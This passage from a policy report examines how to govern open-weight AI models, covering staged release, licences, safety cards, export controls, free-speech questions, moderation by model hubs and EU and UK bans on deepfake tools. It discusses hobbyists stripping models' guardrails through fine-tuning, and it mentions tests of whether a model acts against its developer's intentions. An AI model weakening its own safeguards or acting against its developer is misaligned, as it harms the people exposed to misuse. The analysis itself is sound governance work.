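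A law requiring every developer to filter its data would therefore be too crude. It would suit the risk of biological weapons, but it would do little about harassment and might damage models meant for cybersecurity. A better rule would require developers of the most capable models to reduce whatever risks the tampering test reveals, and to disclose what they filtered out and how they checked the result. Developers could then adopt better methods as they appear.

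### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers before it publishes the weights. It can then watch how people use the model, correct problems and, if necessary, cancel the release of the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in this order, although it may have had commercial reasons.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. To learn what people will do with the weights, the developer might even choose not to block harmful training data. That would give it realistic evidence of how people modify the model, which it can't collect once the weights are public. But a patient criminal who knows the weights will soon be available has no reason to misuse the model where the developer can see it, so staged release is better at revealing accidents and common misuses than carefully planned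 attacks.

Some methods fall between offering a model as a service and releasing it in full. A developer can publish most of a model and keep the rest on its servers, so that nobody can run it independently, or make the model run only on particular secure hardware. Casper and colleagues find neither option ready for general use. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Requiring secure hardware creates a barrier for small developers, who are among those who benefit most from open models.

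Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue for tiered release, under which a model's risks determine how openly its developer can offer it. The developer of a small translation model could publish it on a model hub without restrictions. A model that fails a tampering test in biology might be available only through the developer's servers, or to vetted researchers. The university team that wants to study an unguarded model could still do so without the developer releasing it to everyone.

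Tiers avoid treating all open models alike, but someone has to decide which tier each model belongs in. If developers decide for themselves, competition will push them towards the most open tier. Leaving the decision to a government agency would be slower and, in the United States, legally risky, because the agency would become a licensing authority.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can publish an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model, such as making weapons or harassing others. It can also write these restrictions into the licence, but neither practice is common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found an acceptable use policy for only 21.2% of them, while 61.4% had a permissive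 open-source licence such as Apache 2.0.

A permissive licence can undermine a usage policy published alongside it. Apache 2.0, for example, allows use for any purpose, so it contradicts a policy on the developer's website that forbids certain uses. Chae and colleagues expect the licence to prevail in many cases. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but most of them carry the Apache licence and the documentation doesn't mention the policy. Since people have built more than 150,000 models on Qwen, the omission affects a large share of all modifiers.

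A developer can remove the contradiction by writing the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does with Llama. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for AI models, with an acceptable use policy attached. Like Llama's licence, it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard.

The licence might still be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rely on copyright, and copyright requires a human author. Weights come from an automated process, so courts may decide that nobody owns the copyright in them. The developer could argue instead that the downloader agreed to a contract, but American courts are sceptical of terms that someone never actively accepted and may not have seen. Making people click to accept the terms before downloading would help, although the terms would not bind someone who got a copy from a third party.

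The developer also has to notice the breach and identify the person responsible before it can sue, so an anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's guardrails can ignore all these terms. A criminal who has already decided to break more serious laws is unlikely to follow them either.

Established businesses are more likely to comply with a licence. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that use open models, calls licensing "the threshold issue" and warns that many models carry special terms on commercial use and redistribution. A licence could therefore require businesses to retest a model after fine-tuning it, and some would do so because their lawyers or customers insisted. For other users, a licence mainly gives the developer grounds to ask a model hub to remove a copy.

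### What should modifiers be told?

Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, 498 had a model card, which is a page describing what the model does and how its developer trained it. About three-quarters of the 500 had documentation that mentioned safety. But the safety information was often a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and rarely explained what the developer had tested or what made the model fail. The more popular models did not have better documentation, so developers don't seem to be responding to demand from users.

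Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would list the models and AI-generated data used to build the new model, explain where its safety training came from, and describe how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. People who modify the model would fill in a card for their own versions, so that the next person could trace the model's history.

Guidance in the model card would help the careless start-up more than anything else the original developer could do. Besides the warning about fine-tuning that a knowledge test would depend on, the card could include a short set of questions for checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and a link to a filter that the start-up could install. Adding these would take the original developer very little work.

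The EU's open-source exemption works against this, but lawmakers could keep it for most of the paperwork and still require a warning about fine-tuning.

Cards have limits, some of which Chae and colleagues acknowledge. Developers write their own cards and may leave out embarrassing results. A card can also get separated from its model as people copy and convert the model. Hobbyists who remove guardrails on purpose don't need the warning, and some might use a detailed card to find the safeguards still in place. Developers should therefore give modifiers the overall results and a way to check their work, and share the details of successful attacks only with auditors.

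### The dispute of July 2026

These duties became part of a larger argument in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, although later tests found it much worse at hacking. The Trump administration considered action against Chinese open models, including sanctions on laboratories it accused of copying American models through distillation.

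Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by 25 companies and organisations on 24 July, opposes broad restrictions. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, later counted more than 230 supporters.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying for the most expensive one. They say open weights also create competition and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

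The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions". They support testing in general terms but don't propose requiring it.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good, and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

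Amodei instead asked for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model acts against its developer's intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also called for tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China and for action against large-scale distillation.

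### Weighing the two positions

Both sides oppose a general ban, so their disagreement is narrower than the publicity suggested. They disagree partly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's comparison with open-source software is fairly persuasive for computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where an attacker might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The answer probably differs between fields, so it makes more sense to assess each field separately than to assume either answer for all of them.

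The letter also doesn't address a weakness in the comparison with software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, others can read the code and correct it. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, and a corrected model doesn't replace the copies that people already have.

They also disagree about when the government should act. Requiring demonstrated harm first, as the letter does, is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but by then a dangerous open-weight model is permanently available. Outside sexual imagery, though, there is little evidence that open models have added much risk so far, and officials who act on predictions alone could block useful models without preventing any harm. Testing before release is a sensible compromise because it produces evidence about a particular model while there is still time to act on it.

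Anthropic's proposal leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a developer may still publish the weights if its model fails the test and it can't fix the problem. The answer determines whether the rule only requires disclosure or can ban a model's release. The proposal also doesn't specify who would run the tests or what result would be unacceptable.

Each side has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who trains or runs open models, Meta publishes them, and Hugging Face hosts them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was the aim. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. A testing requirement would also add little to Anthropic's costs, since it already tests its models. But commercial interest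 doesn't fully explain who signed the letter. OpenAI and Google supported it even though they too earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, though both have also published open ones.

People without an obvious stake have reached a similar compromise. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, opposes a ban on Chinese models but favours mandatory safety testing for all models. By contrast, the American government has left open weights out of its voluntary review.

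### Would restrictions miss their target?

Critics argue that restrictions would mainly affect the wrong people. Hedlin worries that an American ban would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models, and an article in Just Security makes the same argument. American regulators would then have less influence over the models that people modify.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. It urges policymakers to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and have serious side effects.

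These objections are strong against a ban but weaker against testing. Requiring tests for only the most capable models would delay a few releases by weeks or months. It would drive users to Chinese models only if the delay were long or many American models failed. The objections do show why one country's rules can't solve the problem. The foreign laboratory in the test cases could publish a model that an American laboratory had to withhold, and modifiers would start from that model.

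Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-designed biological weapons threaten it too. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) analyses a July speech in which President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. An agreement on testing for biological risks is therefore possible, but developers and regulators elsewhere can't count on it.

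### What can export controls still reach?

American export law gives the government considerable power over weights that are still private. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the department relied partly on its authority to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

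Most of this power disappears once the weights are published. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that American export regulations generally don't cover "published" software and technology. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but not on those of open ones. The next administration abandoned the rule, but the rule's treatment of modified models is still instructive.

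Under that rule, a company that built a closed model from an open one could have needed an export licence if it added enough training. Perkins Coie, also a law firm, gives the threshold as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Like the EU's one-third test, this threshold measured added computation, so it would not have covered a hobbyist who removed a model's refusals. The controls would also generally not have applied if the modifier published the modified model.

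Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". The weights are no longer one of these, but the government can still control things that people can't copy, such as the advanced chips needed to train the next model and run the largest ones. It might also be able to require a licence before a developer posts the weights, on the grounds that posting them makes them available to foreigners everywhere.

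Such a requirement would work badly for open models. Another article in Just Security points out that a developer would have to check who its users were, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse. They would not apply if the hobbyist and the victims were all in the United States, because nothing would be exported.

### Are model weights protected speech?

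An American law that stopped developers from publishing weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning rules that require people to get the government's permission before publishing.

A partial precedent comes from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, treating the source code as speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

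*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and people don't learn ideas by reading them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But it classifies restrictions on releasing open models as a form of prior restraint, so the government would have difficulty defending them if a court ruled that weights are protected.

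Other lawyers think a court might well disagree. One article in Lawfare argues that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression. If so, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that a chatbot's answers are one person's communication to another, since the developer may not know or share the opinions in them, but it accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

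Rozenshtein's distinction seems most convincing for a developer that publishes a general-purpose model. It is less convincing for the university team, which publishes weights so that other scientists can check its findings. In that case, the weights are part of a scientific argument, even if nobody can read them directly.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unresolved whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. In older cases about licences to publish or show films, the Supreme Court required clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. For AI, that would mean a published list of dangerous abilities, a deadline after which the developer could release the model if the agency hadn't objected, and a fast appeal.

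Requiring a developer to test a model and report the results is easier to defend than requiring a licence, because the developer remains free to publish. A developer could still challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make companies speak. It could object, for example, to publishing a warning it disagreed with. A requirement to report factual test results to an agency would probably be harder to challenge than a requirement to print the government's opinion of the model on its model card.

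## Can the sites that host modified models police them?

Once a developer has published its model's weights, the next company a regulator can easily find is the one that hosts the copies. Most modifiers publish through a few model hubs, where most users also look for models. *Moderating model marketplaces*, by Gorwa and Veale (2023), therefore describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. A hub can also delete a file uploaded by an anonymous hobbyist, whom no regulator could fine.

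Hugging Face runs models as well as storing them. Its "Spaces" are small apps that people use in a web browser, and AI Forensics counted 1.5 million of them in July 2026. A hub loses control of a file once somebody downloads it, but it can switch off an app on its own servers at any time.

### What the hubs' rules say

Hugging Face had no content policy when Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the demo. The staff later blocked it, saying they couldn't find a way to restrict it to researchers. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company had adopted a fuller policy by mid-2023. Staff now consider where a model came from, how its developer handles it and how people have used it.

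The policy forbids sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, and models designed to break into computer systems. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the company's terms from August 2026, Hugging Face may remove content or suspend accounts. The company can also act case by case against models that don't fit any listed category.

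Removing guardrails is not on the list. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had held more than 6,500 models labelled as having no guardrails that July. In early October, the site took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It didn't explain why it had removed that model and left up others with similar descriptions, including another unguarded GLM-5.3 from the same account.

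That second model was gated, so users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Uploaders can gate a model and require contact details from anyone who wants it. When Meta released Llama 2, Hugging Face gave access only to people on a list Meta supplied. But Gorwa and Veale found that hubs didn't verify the contact details, and suggest such gates may be only "friction theatre".

Civitai, a hub for image generators, relied heavily on labels. Under its 2023 rules, a moderator would check new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a minor. But the uploader decided whether to mark the model, and people who make sexual images of children are unlikely to apply a label that triggers a review.

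### Why Civitai banned models of real people

Civitai changed its rules much more sharply in May 2025, after its card processor cut it off. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that, from 23 May, customers could no longer use cards to buy memberships or the site's currency for generating images. That week, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including innocent ones. The company said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment firms.

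Journalists had reported for well over a year that people were using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The site had banned such images in 2023 but enforced the ban poorly. Losing card payments led it to impose a complete ban within days. Tensor.Art, a rival site to which many Civitai users had moved, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

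But many of the models survived, because Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before deletion and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that these users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, whose policy forbade many of them. Somebody also built a public search tool for the archive. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the main uploaders.

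Payment companies can force a hub to act faster than legislators have, but only if the hub depends on card payments from the public. They have much less power over a site that gives files away. Their demands can also be far broader than the harm requires, and a person whose lawful work is removed can't appeal to the card company.

### The Digital Services Act and a file of weights

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a system known as notice and action. Hosts must let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content can become liable for it if it doesn't remove it promptly. The Act doesn't require hosts to inspect everything that users upload.

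Gorwa and Veale explain that a notice can make a host liable only if it is precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the problem without a detailed legal or factual investigation. The rule protects lawful speech, because a host that risked liability for every doubtful upload would delete too much.

This works for a sample picture on a model's page, which a moderator can look at and judge. Weights are harder to assess. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and researchers found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its own. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal document, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the document. But most of the harm from modified models doesn't come from stored copies. An app that undresses a woman, for example, creates a new picture from a photograph that may never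 have been on the hub.

Removing a model's guardrails is also generally legal, so a notice that reports only missing guardrails doesn't identify any illegal content. Some laws cover tools as well as their products. British law on child abuse images, for example, includes data that can be converted into such an image. But Transformer noted in 2025 that neither Britain nor the United States had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making sexual deepfakes. The European Parliament has since approved a ban on undressing apps, due to start on 2 December 2026, which should give people who report such apps in the EU a clearer legal basis.

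It is also hard to prove what a model can do. If somebody reports that a model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, the hub has to run the model and find a chemist to judge its answers. Gorwa and Veale doubt that the courts' test for hosts was meant for this kind of evidence. They propose standard "evidence packs", which would tell people what to submit when they report a model, such as the results of particular tests or proof that somebody had misused it elsewhere.

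Regulators may find a hub's own rules easier to enforce than the law on illegal content, since the Digital Services Act also requires hosts to apply their terms proportionately. Hugging Face already prohibits sexual images of people who haven't consented, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a model's weights are illegal before asking whether the company enforces that rule. After AI Forensics published its findings in July 2026, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

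The AI Act adds little, because it doesn't treat a hub as a model's developer or user. But Gorwa and Veale point out that regulators enforcing it can use general product-safety powers to order a host to take something down. For a dangerous language model, such an order would probably work better than complaints from the public, because the regulator could do the testing itself and give the hub a decision instead of an allegation it couldn't check.

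American law protects hosts from liability for most of what their users upload. Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the deepfake apps (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) but didn't cite a duty that the company had broken. She asked how it reviewed apps before they went online, how many it had removed, and how it divided responsibility between itself, the person running the app and the model's developer.

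### Can a hub tell that a model has lost its guardrails?

The simplest way for hubs to find modified models is to search names and descriptions. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used public descriptions to study thousands of deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, and the hubs could easily do the same. But if a label led to deletion, uploaders would stop using it. Some people on Civitai already used code words to hide whom a model depicted. Hubs might do better to restrict access to labelled models than to delete them, because uploaders would have less reason to hide what they had done, and researchers could still count the models.

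A hub can also use a model's recorded ancestry, the older models it was built from, as a baseline for how the model should behave. The record can't show whether a modifier removed anything, and uploaders may leave it out or get it wrong. But if the original model refuses nine out of ten dangerous requests and its descendant refuses one, somebody has probably weakened the guardrails, deliberately or not. Without that comparison, a hub couldn't distinguish an altered model from one that never had guardrails.

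To make the comparison, the hub has to run both models on the same questions. The number of public model repositories grew by about 530,000 between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. Suppose that testing one small language model takes ten minutes on a specialised processor that rents for $3 an hour:

2,500 × (10 ÷ 60) × $3 = $1,250 a day, or about $456,000 a year

This estimate is rough. Many uploads aren't language models, which would lower the total, but the largest models need many processors at once, which would raise it. The estimate also leaves out the staff needed to handle mistakes and appeals, who might cost more than the computing. Hugging Face could probably still afford it, but Civitai, which reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, would have struggled.

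A hub could save most of this money by testing a model only once it starts to get popular. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so a threshold of a few hundred downloads would exempt a large share of models from testing. Some people would download a dangerous model before it was tested, but the hub could stop it from reaching many more.

Moderators need other methods to check image generators, particularly for child abuse material, because they can't lawfully generate such images to test a model. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), from the University of Bristol, proposes inspecting a model's weights and internal calculations for signs that somebody fine-tuned it on abuse images, without generating any pictures. The method is promising but still needs controlled experiments, so it is too early to require hubs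 to use it.

### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it can't technically filter every prompt or scan every output on its platform. That may be true, since outside developers write the apps and each app handles requests in its own way. But in August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app will produce sexual images of a person, and used it to find such apps on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could therefore identify many of the worst apps without monitoring every user.

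It could also make a filter the default in image-editing apps, so that careless developers wouldn't have to think of adding one. The few apps that checked their images mostly used a free component that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Cloud companies are in a similar position when they offer a ready-made service that runs an open model for customers. They can test the model, filter its answers and close accounts. Policing is harder when they only rent out machines, because the customer controls the software. A hospital that rents a machine to keep its records private wouldn't want the cloud company reading its prompts. A sensible rule would require testing and filters for ready-made services. For rented machines, it would require action only in response to specific evidence or an official order.

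Such a rule would most affect very large models, which few people can run at home, and casual image abuse. AI Forensics reports that people who generate sexual deepfakes typically use cloud services instead of their own computers. The rule would have much less effect on offenders who run open models offline.

### Moving elsewhere, research and gatekeepers

Removed files usually turn up again. GitHub deleted copies of DeepNude, an app that makes fake nude images of women, in 2019, but other copies were still there in 2023. People put Meta's first Llama model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network without a central host, soon after Meta tried to limit it to researchers. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a hub that its makers designed so that nobody could moderate it.

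Casual users are less likely to go to that trouble. The people who sent sexual requests to AI Forensics' test apps wanted something that worked in a browser, and many would probably give up if they had to find a file on BitTorrent and install it. Speaking to Stokel-Walker, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguished criminals who remove safeguards themselves from a website that offers the finished model to everybody.

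Nobody seems to have measured how many users give up, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. The Civitai archive suggests the benefit depends on whether the large hubs act together. The models stayed easy to find because people could move them from one major site to another. If Hugging Face had refused them too, their users would have had to rely on smaller, less convenient sites.

Researchers also have a legitimate need for unguarded models. Computer security had the same dispute in 2021, when GitHub removed code that demonstrated a flaw hackers were already exploiting in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected because they publish such code to study attacks and improve defences. GitHub consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule aimed mainly at people who use its servers to deliver an attack. Real identity checks for access to AI models would let a university team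 share its work, though somebody would have to pay for the checks and decide who counts as a researcher.

The objection about gatekeepers is harder to answer. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated President Xi Jinping singing. It said the rightsholder had complained, and cited the underlying software's licence, which banned political activities. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether there had been official pressure, but note that many countries would regard the songs as legitimate satire. They argue that hubs shouldn't enforce whatever conditions a developer writes into a licence.

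A law that made Hugging Face responsible for deciding which models were safe would also give more influence to its owner, Nvidia. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) describes concern that Nvidia's $13 billion acquisition of the company could lead it to favour models that run on Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia promised to keep the platform open. Lawmakers could limit this influence by requiring hubs to publish their criteria, offer an appeal to somebody outside the company and give reasons for each removal, which was not done for the one in October 2026.

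### Which of the four cases can a hub reach?

A hub can do more about the anonymous hobbyist than most regulators can. It can remove the hobbyist's modified model, restrict who can download it or leave it out of search results. The hobbyist can open another account, but far fewer newcomers are likely to find the model.

The hub has much less influence over the start-up, which sells access to its model and has no reason to publish the weights. The hub might show a warning about lost refusals when the start-up downloads the original model. A cloud company could test the finished version if the start-up used its ready-made service, but not if the start-up ran the model on its own machines.

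The university team is easy to reach, and a crude rule would affect it most, because the team would describe its model honestly and use its real name. Gating the model, so that users must request access, would preserve most of its scientific value.

Hugging Face could also refuse to host the foreign laboratory's model, or wait until someone had tested it. That would make the model less convenient for American and European users to get, but the laboratory could still publish it on its own website or a hub in its own country. A popular model brings visitors and customers to the hub that hosts it, so Hugging Face is unlikely to reject one unless the law requires its competitors to do the same.

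## Can bans on harmful uses and liability reach a careless developer?

Instead of regulating open models, lawmakers can ban particular products or acts, such as offering an app that undresses people in photographs. They can also make whoever causes an injury pay for it. Neither approach depends on a developer's revenue or training compute, so an individual can face the same ban or lawsuit as a large company.

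A careless developer is harder to reach than a malicious one because many bans depend on intent. The start-up that accidentally weakened its model's refusals didn't intend any harm. New laws in the EU and Britain address part of this problem with tests based on what a developer should have foreseen or prevented.

### The EU's ban on undressing apps

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the EU's AI Act, mostly postpones or simplifies companies' duties, but it also adds two prohibitions. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). National governments approved it on 29 June (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*,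 2026).

One prohibition covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law if producing such material is the system's purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

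The foreseeability test can cover a careless developer. Suppose two developers put an open image model into an app for retouching holiday photos and don't add a filter. If users can reliably get the app to undress somebody, the developers have broken the law, even though they never wanted it to do that. The example is realistic because most of the image-editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress a person on request.

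The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small businesses, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €500,000 would pay at most €35,000. The start-up would normally answer to a national authority, because the EU's AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

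The prohibitions don't cover most text, including a chatbot's advice on building a weapon or messages encouraging a desperate user to harm himself. The altered models that Sokhansanj counted were all language models, so the prohibitions would affect few of them, if any.

### Which safeguards are enough?

The law doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard, but the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting uses, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider that runs its own app may also have to monitor misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

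A company may still offer a system designed to make sexual images of real people who consent, but it needs a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons, people who couldn't be identified, or minor edits to an existing intimate picture that don't expose more of the person.

For open models, much depends on the words "without requiring significant technical modification". Under the foreseeability test, the original provider isn't responsible for prohibited images that a user can get only by significantly modifying the system. Switching off a filter that came with a download is probably not a significant modification. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the model itself but may take only minutes with free software.

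A court would probably call fine-tuning significant and hold the modifier responsible for the new system if it considered only the technical change. If it considered the effort involved, it might decide otherwise, and original developers would then need safeguards that survive common kinds of tampering. Nobody has shown that such safeguards exist for image models, so this stricter reading could make some open releases unlawful.

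### Does the ban cover weights on their own?

Both prohibitions apply to an "AI system", and the AI Act distinguishes systems from models. Its scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose models. According to the Act's original preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A file of model weights is therefore probably outside both prohibitions, even if somebody fine-tuned it to undress people in images.

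The opposite reading has some support, because the prohibitions refer to a system's training and capabilities, and the suggested safeguards include refusal training, which changes the weights. But this wording also fits a company that trains a model and sells an app built on it, so it doesn't show that lawmakers meant to cover weights on their own. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish internet policy blog, likewise thinks that the ban can cover someone who modifies a model and offers a finished system, but that it doesn't obviously apply to weights.

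The undressing app that runs in a web browser on a model hub is clearly a system. A download that combines weights with a program to run them probably is too. A hobbyist could avoid the ban by uploading only the weights and letting users find a program elsewhere. This is a serious gap, because many deepfake models on the hubs are just files of weights. The European Commission could address it in its guidelines on the ban, which are open for consultation until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)).

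The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under its prohibitions. A hobbyist who gives away an undressing app would do better to argue, as with a free model, that they never placed it on the market because there was no commercial activity.

The law does make some allowance for open releases in what it requires after publication. When users get round a safeguard, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. For a downloaded system, that may mean only publishing a safer version and asking hubs to remove the old one.

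People who use a system to make the prohibited material can also break the AI Act. Alexandersson writes that this includes private individuals, but the prohibition on use applies to "deployers", and the Act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate at home therefore probably isn't breaking the AI Act, though they may be committing a crime under national law.

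### Britain's offences cover the weights

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, passed in April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence covers a file of weights even if its owner gives it away.

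Parliament added the offence because the law banned the images but not the models that offenders had optimised to make them. A government factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 describes offenders who trained models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sold the models. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models that generated likenesses of 128 named victims.

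The offence was still not in force in late August 2026. It takes effect in England and Wales only when the government sets a date by regulations. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also creates an offence concerning tools for making intimate images of people, which has been in force in England and Wales since 29 June. It covers making, adapting or supplying such a tool, but not possessing one, and carries up to three years in prison.

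The child abuse offence covers developers who make or adapt an AI model to create abuse images, although the government's factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers". The factsheet is right about a company whose general-purpose image model somebody else misuses. An independent developer who publishes an ordinary image model and neglects its filters would probably not be guilty either, because the developer didn't make or adapt it to create abuse images.

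The intimate-image offence has a more objective test, which is whether a reasonable person would conclude that the developer supplied the tool for making intimate images, whatever the developer privately intended. The developer has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it without the subject's consent. An app advertised as a way to undress photographs would easily meet this test, but an ordinary photo editor with a poor filter might not.

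| | EU prohibitions | UK child abuse image offence | UK intimate image offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applied since 2 December 2026 | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Weights without an app | Probably not covered | Covered if made or adapted for the purpose | Covered if supplied for the purpose |
| Careless developer of an ordinary image app | Covered if misuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
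| Developer who earns nothing | May escape | Covered | Covered |

### Testing without committing a crime

A researcher who checks whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images may commit a crime by creating one. Britain's Act therefore lets ministers give a legal defence to people they authorise to test models. In its November 2025 announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government said these testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

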